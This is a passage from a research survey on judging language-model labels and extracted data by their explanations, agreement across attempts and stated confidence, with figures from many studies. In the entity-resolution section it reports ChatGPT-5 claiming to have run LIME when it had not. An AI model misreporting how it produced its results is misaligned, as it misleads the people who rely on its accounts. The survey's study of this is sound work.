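The same approach could include a language model as one more judge, with its own strictness. This would be useful for methods like EVADE, where the best cut-off for accepting an explanation ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 depending on the model and the setting. Zuo and colleagues had to use human labels to choose those cut-offs. Strictness doesn't affect a single judge's ranking, but if several judges divide the labels between them, whether a label is kept may depend on which judge scores it. Estimating strictness separately from the quality of the explanations requires several judges to score the same explanations. Adjusting for strictness would not help Llama 3.1 8B, because its rankings were close to chance.

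### Asking the opposite question

EVADE prompts a model to justify each label, whether or not it is right. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, use the same kind of loaded question as a test. They were building a guardrail, a small program that flags unsafe requests to a chatbot and highlights the words that make them unsafe. Their training data already labeled each request as safe or unsafe but didn't show which words were responsible.

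To get the words, Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini two questions about every request: why is it considered safe, and why is it considered unsafe? One of the questions always rests on a false assumption, which the model can reject because the reply form has fields for its own verdict. Islam and Surdeanu kept an explanation only if both replies gave the known label, and then kept only the words that the two replies shared. One request was for help with hacking an account and stealing personal data. GPT-4o-mini answered "unsafe" both times, and the shared words were "hack" and "steal personal data".

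Between 66% and 86% of the requests in three datasets passed. One expert marked the unsafe words in 50 requests from each dataset and agreed moderately with the method (kappa between 0.44 and 0.55). Most disagreements were about where a phrase ended, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone".

Islam and Surdeanu also compared their method with a jury of three small open models that had to agree on every word. Guardrails trained on the jury's words matched the expert less closely on all three datasets. On one of them, the larger guardrail had an F1 of 52% with the jury's words and 66% with the words from the two questions. But the jury didn't include GPT-4o-mini, so the better result may come from using a better model rather than from asking opposite questions.

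The method takes the label as given, so it can't find wrong labels in its present form. If a dataset marks a harmless request as unsafe and GPT-4o-mini answers "safe" to both questions, the method discards the explanation and keeps the label. Islam and Surdeanu don't report how often this happened, or how often the model agreed with whichever question it received. Separating these cases would be useful because a label the model disagrees with under both questions should be rechecked, while an explanation deserves little trust if the model's verdict changes with the question.

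It isn't clear how well this would work for natural language inference. EVADE's models could leave a label unexplained and almost never did, but their prompt didn't require a verdict, whereas GPT-4o-mini had to give one. VariErr would make a good test. An experimenter could ask a model why each label is right and why it is wrong, and count how often the verdict changes for the 129 errors and for the other 749 labels.

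Asking a model why it rejected an alternative can also produce claims that a program can check. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between candidates, such as films, using short profiles. The models then named a candidate they had ruled out and said what its profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact the model said was missing.

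Rastogi also tested whether true complaints had influenced the choice, by adding the missing fact to the profile and asking the model again. In one of three runs, the model switched to the rejected candidate more often after this change than after the addition of an irrelevant sentence, with an odds ratio of 3.6. The other two runs showed no clear difference. A false complaint is a flaw in the explanation whatever caused the choice. It is also evidence that the answer is wrong if its likelihood ratio is above 1, meaning that false complaints are more common with wrong answers than with right ones.

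## Agreement among many explanations as a confidence score

A model can also explain the same item several times, and a program can score how well the attempts agree. Models usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so a second attempt to find a company's founding year may follow different reasoning and end in a different year. Ten attempts that all end in 1998 seem a better reason to believe that year than a single convincing explanation. Nobody has to read the explanations to compute the score, and experimenters can test it against known answers.

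### Counting votes

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the idea as a way of getting better answers. The model reasons through a question up to 40 times, and the answer that the most attempts reach wins. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this raised the accuracy of the model PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Researchers later began to use the winning answer's share of the votes as a confidence score:

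confidence = attempts that give the majority answer / all attempts

Voting works best when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model gets a founding year right in only three of ten attempts, and the other seven give seven different years. The right year still wins, and its 30% share indicates that the answer is doubtful. But the score doesn't depend on the content of the explanations, so two attempts that reach the same year count as agreeing even if their reasons contradict each other.

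### Weighting each explanation

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, let the explanations affect the score. Their method, which they call stable explanations, applies to questions with a fixed set of options and has three steps:

1. The model writes several explanations for the question, five in the main experiments. The method discards the answers that come with them.
2. The model sees the question with one explanation at a time and decides whether the explanation is correct given the question. The probability it assigns to "true" is the explanation's support score, ρ.
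3. The model answers the question again with each explanation in its prompt. The method records the probability of every option, p(a), where voting would record only the winner.

The confidence in answer a is then an average of those probabilities, weighted by the support scores:

confidence(a) = Σ ρₙ pₙ(a) / Σ ρₙ

Suppose three explanations have support scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the model's probability for a label is 0.8 given the first, 0.7 given the second and 0.1 given the third. The weighted confidence is (0.72 + 0.42 + 0.01) / 1.6, or about 0.72. A plain average would give 0.53, and a vote would give two out of three. The third explanation has little effect on the weighted confidence because the model rated it a poor fit for the question.

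Becker and Soatto want the support score to screen out explanations like "the answer is always (a)", which are unrelated to the question but could make the model very confident. The score resembles the validity scores in EVADE, but those measure how well an explanation supports its label.

To test this, they had GPT-3.5 argue for both correct and wrong answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The probability the model assigned to an explanation's wording barely separated the two groups. The support score did better because some explanations for wrong answers stood out with low scores. Asking the model instead whether an explanation was the most likely one, or whether it completely described the question, did not separate correct from wrong answers. All three prompts are about something like plausibility, and a user would need questions with known answers to find out which wording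 works.

### Better rankings on two old models

The next table gives the average AUROC (the chance that a score ranks a correct answer above a wrong one) over five sets of questions, including some on medicine, law and physics.

| Confidence score | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| confidence stated by the model | 0.610 | 0.671 |
| probability of the answer, without explanations | 0.742 | 0.797 |
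| votes among five reasoned answers | 0.789 | 0.801 |
| stable explanations, ordinary prompt | 0.800 | 0.859 |
| stable explanations, step-by-step prompt | 0.802 | 0.852 |

On GPT-4-turbo, the ordinary version's lead over voting came almost entirely from two of the five sets, the misconceptions and a set of common-sense questions. Each set had only 100 questions, and the model got about 15 wrong in each of those two, so either AUROC could easily be off by 0.1.

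Question length does not reliably predict how much the method helps. Becker and Soatto suggest that it helps less with short, simple questions, and on GPT-3.5-turbo it did slightly worse than the best alternative on the two sets with the shortest questions. But on one of those sets, the common-sense questions, its AUROC on GPT-4-turbo was 0.875, compared with 0.755 for the best alternative.

Calibration did not improve. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.139 on GPT-4-turbo, compared with 0.137 for voting, and on GPT-3.5-turbo it was also larger than for voting. The scores can help a company decide which values to check first, but they are less reliable for estimating how many are wrong.

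### What the explanations add to the votes

Becker and Soatto tested the parts of their method separately on GPT-3.5-turbo. Averaging the answer probabilities with equal weights gave a mean AUROC of 0.805, and adding the support scores raised it only to 0.811. (The 0.811 is higher than either figure in the table because the test apparently used the step-by-step prompt for the law questions and the ordinary prompt for the others.) Weighting votes by support scores gave 0.767, worse than the 0.789 from counting them equally. Most of the gain over voting therefore came from recording probabilities, and very little came from judging the explanations.

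The explanations did help in another way, because the model read them before it produced the probabilities. Without any explanation, the answer's probability had an AUROC of 0.742. This rose to 0.800 when the model wrote explanations before choosing an answer, and to 0.766 when it wrote them afterwards. An explanation seems more useful as something that can change the model's answer than as a text for the model to grade.

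In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use reasoning in a similar way on mathematics problems. When a model has finished a solution, their program goes back to the end of the reasoning, adds the words "The final answer is", and has the model complete the sentence. The second answer matched the first for 87.6% of correct solutions and 24.7% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio in favor of a correct solution is therefore about 3.5 for a match and about 0.16 for a mismatch, so a mismatch is strong evidence of an error. Most wrong answers in Akimitsu's experiment passed a different check, which asked a grader whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

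Yu and colleagues then combined this signal with the votes from eight attempts and improved AUROC by 4.3% over the votes alone. The comparison somewhat favours their method because the combined score also uses the probabilities of the words in the reasoning and comes from a classifier trained on problems with known answers, while vote counting involves no training. Someone checking a table would need a few hundred cells with known values to train a similar classifier, and the match rates could be quite different for tables.

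Other recent methods look at the reasoning in more detail. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2025) joins the steps from several attempts into a graph and estimates confidence partly from how the paths converge. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) gives each vote a weight c, calculated from features of its reasoning chain:

confidence(a) = Σ cₙ [attempt n gives a] / Σ cₙ

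The bracket is 1 if the attempt gives answer a and 0 if it doesn't. Becker and Soatto's weighted votes had the same form and did worse than plain votes, so a method like this needs better weights than the support scores.

### Models that reason at length

A model that already considers several approaches before answering might gain less from repeated attempts. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. Its combined score averages the vote share and the model's stated confidence in the winning answer. The table gives AUROC.

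| Confidence score | Mathematics | Other science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| stated confidence, one attempt | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| stated confidence, average of eight | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| votes, eight attempts | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| both, two attempts | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| both, eight attempts | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two attempts scored by both agreement and the model's stated confidence beat eight attempts scored by either signal alone. This saves computation, since every attempt requires another long stretch of reasoning. It also suggests that asking for a confidence can be worthwhile even when the number is poor on its own, because the model may report low confidence in an answer it keeps repeating.

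Del and colleagues also had a model read the full reasoning and rate its confidence in the answer. When the model was told to check the steps, AUROC was 0.738 in mathematics, 0.764 in science and 0.715 in the humanities. Asking for a confidence rating along with the answer gave 0.732, 0.772 and 0.700, so reading the reasoning added almost nothing. Telling the model to look for hedging worked worst, even though Ahtisham and colleagues found hedging words much more common in the reasons they collected for wrong labels than for correct ones.

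### Tables and documents

For structured data, the evidence favours agreement over the model's own confidence rating, but the tests compare only answers, not explanations. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) asked five models from 2024 and 2025 questions about tables. On one set, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 99.5% but was right 76.2% of the time, and its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52). On a harder set, scores based on agreement had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86, compared with 0.42 to 0.77 for the models' own ratings.

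One of Voss's scores, which does not depend on randomness, counts how many of the model's answers match when the program presents the same table in four file formats (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV). Because only the format differs, a change of answer means that the model was reacting to the formatting. Accuracy was above 85% when all four answers agreed and below 40% when fewer than three did. For a model that is right 70% of the time, a rise to 85% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence did better than this score on the easier set (0.81 versus 0.78).

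Agreement was less impressive on business documents such as invoices. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.744 for agreement among five extractions of a field, compared with 0.692 for stated confidence. Measuring agreement also requires running the extraction five times instead of once.

Some systems already use agreement to decide what people should check. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) extracts results from medical studies and marks a number as high confidence only if every attempt returns exactly the same number, the source clearly refers to the right group of patients, and the number requires no calculation. The last two conditions are sensible because they concern the source and not just the model's behaviour. But the rule also gives high confidence when every attempt returns "not reported", which might happen when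 the model can't read a table in a scanned article.

### The same mistake every time

Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model always makes. If a model takes a company's founding year from the website's copyright line every time, fifty attempts will produce fifty reasonable explanations and the same wrong year. The vote share will be 100%, and the support scores may also be high.

More attempts do not reveal mistakes that the model makes every time. Suppose a table contains 100 wrong values, and the model repeats 40 of those mistakes on every attempt. A company that rechecks only the values on which the attempts disagree will find at most 60 of the errors, however many attempts it makes.

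In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's standard answer is wrong and 15 further attempts all give an answer with the same meaning. They compared nine models of different sizes on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Most of the errors that disappear in larger models are ones that checking for agreement could have caught, so this check may miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

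A score based on how much the answers varied in meaning had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The second range is low partly because self-consistent errors are defined as those with perfect agreement. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, so the score can rate them as less reliable than these errors. Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. When the models judged whether their own answers were true, AUROC was 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent errors and 0.67 to 0.85 for the others.

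On hard questions, such errors can be very common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each person asked each of their questions 50 times. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, everyone who tried GPT-4.1 (usually two or three people) got a confident wrong answer. A minority of the questions may have been ambiguous or had an incorrect answer key.

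Judging by these figures, high agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. GPT-4.1's majority answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when agreement was high, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the ratio was about 1.4 without step-by-step reasoning and 1.9 with it. Ding finds that the reasoning clearly made answers more accurate, but the evidence that it made agreement a better signal is weaker.

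GPT-4.1 gave these answers without step-by-step reasoning, so a model that reasons might do better. Ding's small check on newer models gave mixed results. Claude Opus 4.7, which reasons internally, answered 48 of the questions ten times each, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of questions. Shuffling the options between attempts would make some of these errors show up as disagreement, as changing the file format does for tables. On one of Voss's models, combining agreement across formats with ordinary voting raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.82.

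### Asking different models

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues used this to improve a small classifier that predicts errors from a model's internal activity. When they also gave the classifier the activity of a second model that had read the same answer, its AUROC for self-consistent errors rose in every test. The method requires open models because companies don't usually give customers access to a model's internal activity.

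Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models give the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

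The two findings are compatible. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers. Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model got right, and had the models write their own answers. The chance that a second model repeats an error is more relevant to someone checking data, and it is probably higher when the model chooses among three labels than when it gives a founding year.

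Voting across models tends to improve results. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) selected one of 12 candidate answers from the same model, either by self-consistency or by agreement with other models. Agreement with other models did better on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. Shared errors limit the method, and the paper estimates this limit at close to zero for competition mathematics, 0.030 for GPQA (the science questions that Ding used) and 0.143 for MMLU-Pro, a broad test with ten options per question.

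Adding another model's disagreement to a confidence score helps less reliably. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested this with five small models on ambiguous questions. AUROC rose for four of them, from 0.645 to 0.75 in the best case, and fell slightly for the fifth.

The choice of models matters because similar models more often give the same wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how different 38 models were by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by their texts. It then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086, about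 half as much but still above chance.

A second model also helps little if the source text is wrong. *Beyond Logprobs* describes models confidently copying the garbled text that scanning software produces from an unreadable page. If the software misreads a 3 as an 8, every model that works from its text may return the 8, and the explanation that the number appears in the document will be true. Finding the error requires checking the original page.

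## Matched records and sentiment labels tested against known answers

Scores based on agreement make little use of an explanation's content, but a program can test the claims in some explanations. Record matching, also called entity resolution, is a simple example. A company that merges two product catalogues has to decide which listings describe the same item. A language model can answer "yes" or "no" for each pair of listings and rate how much each field contributed to its answer. If the model relied on a field, removing that field should tend to change the answer.

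### Removing the fields that the model named

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, collected answers and explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Seven contain real listings of things such as beers, restaurants and cameras. The other three are synthetic, so the models can't have seen them in training. F1 ranged from 0.59 for Llama on watches to 1 for all three models on restaurants.

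One of the paper's examples compares a record for a "Nikon D850" with a "Full-frame CMOS" sensor to a record for a "Nikon D750" with a "CMOS" sensor. The model answers that they don't match. Its explanation gives the name D750 an importance of 0.7, the name D850 0.6, the full-frame sensor 0.2 and the other sensor 0.01. To test this explanation, a program can remove the top-rated half of the fields, here the two names, and run the model again. If the answer changes to "yes", the names mattered. If it stays "no", something else may have determined the answer, or the model may default to "no" when it has too little information.

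The models also had to give a counterfactual, a changed version of the pair that would reverse the answer. Here, changing "D850" to "D750" could be enough. The program makes the change and queries the model again, and the counterfactual is valid if the answer flips. (This validity is unrelated to the validity scores in EVADE.) A model can easily pass the test by changing far more than necessary, since copying one record over the other will turn almost any non-match into a match. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between validity and small changes when models wrote their own counterfactuals.

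For a whole dataset, the program removes the top-rated 10% of fields from every pair, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and recalculates F1 each time. Teofili and colleagues define faithfulness as the area under the curve of these F1 scores. Despite the name, a lower score is better, because it means the model's matching got much worse soon after it lost the fields it had rated highest.

The models' own ratings of whole fields gave areas of 0.15 to 0.32. Slower methods, which find the important fields by repeatedly altering the records and checking the models' answers, gave areas below 0.1. Between 63% and 81% of the models' counterfactuals for whole fields were valid, compared with 82% to 100% for the slower methods.

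The models' accounts of how they had produced the ratings were also unreliable. When Teofili and colleagues asked, ChatGPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME, a standard method that alters the input many times and fits a simple formula to the results. It had not run LIME, and several of its replies stated that the numbers were placeholders. Claude's replies described a rule of thumb for comparing fields and stated that it had not run LIME. One reason for such unreliable accounts, according to Herrewijnen and colleagues, is that a model generates an explanation by the same process as its answer, without separate access to how it reached that answer.

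### Right matches and wrong ones

Teofili and colleagues then compared explanations of correct and incorrect predictions. The next table shows Claude's figures for correct predictions minus its figures for incorrect ones.

| Prompt | Difference in faithfulness area | Difference in valid counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| no examples | -0.471 | -12 points |
| step-by-step reasoning | -0.480 | +13 points |
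| ten worked examples | -0.090 | +11 points |

A smaller area is better, so the negative numbers in the middle column mean that Claude's ratings were more faithful when its answer was correct. The first two differences are very large for a measure that can't exceed 1. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama, the difference was between -0.05 and 0 with every prompt. Counterfactuals are a less consistent sign of a correct answer, since with one of the three prompts, Claude's were valid less often when its answer was correct.

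One problem with the faithfulness comparison is that the paper doesn't specify whether F1 measured agreement with the correct answers or with the model's original answers. F1 normally measures agreement with the correct answers. In that case, a set of only wrong predictions has an F1 of 0 before the program removes anything, and the score can only rise as wrong answers become right. A larger area for wrong predictions would then suggest that the explanations had named fields that mattered, the opposite of the paper's reading. That reading makes sense if F1 measured agreement with the model's original answers. The paper defines faithfulness relative to the model's own decisions, which favours this possibility.

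If so, the gap probably comes from Claude's explanations and not from wrong answers being harder to overturn. The slower methods worked equally well on correct and incorrect predictions, so the wrong answers did depend on particular fields, but Claude was worse at naming those fields. Teofili and colleagues suggest that difficult pairs may cause both the wrong answer and the muddled explanation.

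Even a gap this large doesn't help someone who only reads the explanations, because the camera names would look like a sensible reason for "no" whether or not removing them changed the answer. The user has to run the test to find out, and that takes six more requests per pair at the levels used in the paper. The user would also need a score for each pair, such as how many fields the program can remove before the answer flips, but the paper reports only averages over groups. A few hundred pairs with known answers would show whether such a score identifies errors better than six more votes would.

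The gap was also smallest with the ten-example prompt, which generally produced the most faithful explanations. A company that adds examples to get better explanations may therefore lose most of the warning they give about wrong answers. Explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Llama gave hardly any warning even without the examples.

### Sentiment toward people in the news

A news article can praise a programme, criticise the minister responsible and quote the opposition without taking its side. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) study systems that label the sentiment toward each named person or organisation as negative, neutral or positive. Their main system is a small classifier trained on labelled articles. They also use Gemma 3 27B, an open language model, which returns an explanation and several structured fields with each label.

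In an exploratory pilot, Chatterjee and colleagues used the explanation and the other fields as inputs for verifying the answer, and found no reliable gain. The paper describes this test in only a few sentences and a figure. The pilot covered one language model, Gemma, with one response per item, and they stress that other explanations or fields might still help. Gemma was also a weak labeller without the classifier's help, with an F1 5 to 32 points below the classifier's, depending on the dataset.

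The classifier's confidence was much more informative. Chatterjee and colleagues ran each item ten times through each of three trained copies, with parts of the network randomly switched off, and averaged the 30 predictions. They then ranked the items by the probability of the chosen label. The next table shows their results for the least confident 10%. The last two columns are calculated from their error rates.

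| News | Error rate overall | Error rate in least confident 10% | Share of all errors found there | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian | 13.2% | 42.2% | 32% | 0.21 |
| Slovenian, AspectBench | 7.6% | 33.6% | 44% | 0.16 |
| Slovenian, SentiCoref | 20.1% | 41.7% | 21% | 0.35 |
| English | 16.5% | 45.2% | 27% | 0.24 |

On all four datasets, the classifier's low-confidence labels were wrong two to four times as often as usual, so low confidence was good evidence of an error. But this confidence is the classifier's, not Gemma's, so the pilot doesn't show that Gemma's explanations are a worse guide to errors than Gemma's own confidence. When Gemma reconsidered the classifier's labels, its prompt already contained the classifier's probabilities, so an explanation that only repeated them would add no information. A company that wants to send only doubtful items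 to a language model also can't use that model's explanations to choose them, because the model hasn't written them yet.

It was also difficult to correct the classifier's errors without introducing new ones. On SentiCoref, the least confident 10% contained 216 items, of which the classifier had mislabelled 90. A second classifier corrected 24 of these errors but made 59 correct labels wrong. Gemma, when it could see the name of the person or organisation, corrected 11 and made 9 correct labels wrong. Correcting all 90 errors would have raised F1 by 9.1 points, but the best of these methods raised it by 0.9.

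A language model's stated confidence can also help check its answers. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B filled in grammatical features of languages, giving a reason and a confidence for each. On 180 items that people also reviewed, its accuracy rose with its confidence, and every answer it marked as high confidence was correct. Most of its reasons were consistent with the evidence in the prompt, but the paper warns that consistent reasons aren't necessarily right.

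Explanations of wrong sentiment labels differ on average from explanations of correct ones. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had DeepSeek-R1 label and explain 25,000 film reviews, along with news articles and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. A simple classifier based on word counts picked out the five words in each text that most supported a label and the five that most contradicted it. For correct sentiment labels, the explanations mentioned 28% of the supporting words and 13% of the contradicting ones. For wrong labels, they mentioned 21% and 20%. The difference was larger for the short descriptions, with 52% and 12% for correct labels and 30% and 21% for wrong ones.

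The paper's definitions don't make clear whether a word has to support DeepSeek-R1's label or the simple classifier's. If it is the classifier's, the result may be close to trivial. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 wrongly calls a review positive and the classifier correctly calls it negative. An explanation that defends "positive" will mention the positive words, and these count as contradicting evidence. Comparing the two labels could give much the same warning. Patil doesn't test whether the explanation adds anything to that comparison, or how well it would identify individual errors.

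### What explanations add to confidence

An explanation score can predict errors well on its own and still add nothing useful to a confidence score, because both may flag the same items. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) gives an example of the reverse, adding stated confidence to a score computed from the model's reasoning. On medical questions, Gemini's stated confidence had an area under the curve of 0.751 by itself, but adding it raised the reasoning score's area under the curve by only 0.002. For Claude on a broad set of exam questions, adding stated confidence raised it by 0.112.

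In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) ran an early test of what explanations add to probabilities. They used InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and first checked whether the facts in each explanation matched the source text and whether the answer followed from the explanation. The table shows the share of explanations that passed, calculated from the paper's overall figures for 250 questions of each kind.

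| Questions | What had to hold | Passed with correct answers | Passed with wrong answers | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple puzzles | facts match the text | 88% | 8% | 11 |
| simple puzzles | answer follows | 98% | 92% | 1.1 |
| multi-step questions | facts match the text | 98% | 49% | 2.0 |
| multi-step questions | answer follows | 98% | 80% | 1.2 |

In the puzzles, a model might read that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, and then have to name who hangs out with a student. A sound explanation repeats those two sentences, so a program can check that they appear in the puzzle. When the program rejected answers whose explanations contained made-up facts and moved on to the model's next most likely answer, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. Checking whether the answer followed from the explanation was almost no help in judging whether the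 answer was correct, much as in Akimitsu's experiment.

Few explanations are as easy to look up as those in the puzzles. For the other tasks, Ye and Durrett approximated factual accuracy by the share of the explanation's words that also appear in the source text. They combined this number, v, with the model's probabilities for the possible answers, p:

adjusted probabilities = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

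W and b are weights learned from a few labelled examples, and softmax makes the results add up to 1. On natural language inference with 128 labelled examples, adjusting the probabilities alone gave 65.4% accuracy, and including the overlap gave 68.5%. With 32 examples, including the overlap made no difference.

The score for the multi-step questions is average accuracy as the model answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. The probability alone scored 64.4, and adding word overlap raised this to 68.8 with 64 labelled examples. These gains over confidence are real but only three or four points, on a model that is now very old. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since an explanation can copy most of a sentence and change the one number that matters.

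Megagon Labs' annotation procedure uses more signals. Its verifier takes 73 features of the explanation, 70 of the input text and 7 of the label, including the probability the model gave it. The verifier found wrong labels better than that probability alone did. In its summary, the lab doesn't report the explanations' contribution separately, so the text features might account for much of the gain.

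Ahtisham and colleagues' classifier used only the explanations. It accepted about 85% of correct labels and 24% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, as estimated from their reported precision, recall and accuracy. They did not compare it with the labelling models' confidence, so it isn't clear whether the classifier would help someone who already has a confidence score.

The paper's own example shows that hedging is hard to interpret. In its explanation for one wrong label, Gemini wrote that a teacher was clarifying "the idea that the measurement might not be the whole volume". The paper treats "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but the word is part of the idea the teacher was clarifying. A classifier that counts such words may partly be learning which lessons are hard to label.

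A count of hedging words can also reflect length, because longer texts contain more words of every kind. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems. The count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after controlling for length. Ahtisham and colleagues measured hedging per 100 words, which avoids the simplest form of this problem.

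Length is an unreliable guide. In the same paper, length had an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to choosing a label. *CoRA* (2026) found similar differences between subjects for a wider set of language features. Many of the AUROCs for medical and science questions were between 0.50 and 0.60. On mathematics, the AUROC for one model was 0.741 after training designed to align its reasoning with its confidence, compared with 0.592 after ordinary training.

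*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions about images and compared wrong "yes" answers with right ones. Measures of the reasoning distinguished the two clearly better than confidence in the final answer did. The length of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.776, and the model's uncertainty about its words while reasoning had an AUROC of 0.786. Uncertainty about the final answer did worse than chance, so the model was, if anything, slightly more certain when it was wrong. But neither of the two successful measures depends on whether the reasons are good.

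*Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) trained detectors on models' internal activity and found that including the full reasoning had mixed effects and sometimes made detection worse. The paper suggests that differences in style can obscure the signs of a wrong answer.

A detector can also seem to assess the reasoning when its scores depend mostly on the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested for this by replacing the final answer in each text with the correct one, or by deleting the lines that announced it. Several detectors' scores changed sharply, although the rest of the reasoning was the same. A company could test its own detector in a similar way by deleting every mention of the label from the explanations, retraining the detector and measuring how much of its accuracy remains.

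## Extracted study data and program repairs whose explanations can be checked

An explanation is easier to test when it refers to something outside the model. Models that extract data from scientific papers often supply quotations, which a checker can find in the paper and read in context. Models that repair software usually describe the fault they are trying to fix, and a developer can run the program to see whether it fails that way.

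### Extracting data from research papers

A systematic review collects the studies on a question and compares them. Reviewers read each paper and fill in a table with details such as the number of participants. Schroeder, Jaldi and Zhang (2025), in *Large Language Models with Human-In-The-Loop Validation for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, had three models do this for 112 studies of virtual characters that teach schoolchildren. Nine of the table's 24 columns were for facts normally found in a paper. For the other 15, the model had to classify something, such as the character's role.

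The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with the human coders on 83% of the stated facts but only 65% of the classifications. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that a person should check every value, and built a program called AIDE for doing so. AIDE displays the paper next to the model's answers. Pressing a "Source" button shows the model's reasoning, if there is any, and scrolls to the relevant page. The user then records or corrects the answer. Schroeder and colleagues expect this to save time, but they didn't measure the saving or count how often the page supported the answer.

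Accuracy in other studies varies with the subject and with what counts as a match. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 92.4% agreement with human reviewers. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, reports about 80% accuracy for single models, with 82% on clinical studies and 72% on social science. When GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted the same value, accuracy was 94%. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues tested Elicit, a commercial research assistant, on medical trials. Half of its entries contained at least as much information as the human reviewer's, and most of the others were valid but omitted important details.

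In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues also tested Elicit on papers from seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. On papers they hadn't used to develop the prompts, 86.6% of Elicit's answers were correct. On a subset of 208 answers, two people working independently disagreed on 1.9%, while Elicit disagreed with the reference answers on 10.6%.

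### Finding the quotation and judging its support

A quotation can fail because the paper doesn't contain it or because its words don't support the extracted value. *TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in a model that extracts facts from physics papers, such as the material studied and the instrument settings. A program found 503 of the model's 545 quotations in the papers.

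Two of the researchers then reviewed 334 of the extracted facts. The model had marked 268 of these as supported by the paper, and 186 of those (69%) had a correct value and a sound citation. Another 27 had a correct value but a faulty citation, for example because the model had paraphrased the text or joined separate fragments. The remaining 55 were too vague, in the wrong column or unsupported by the quotation. The reviewers started with facts that the program had flagged, so a random sample would probably have contained fewer errors.

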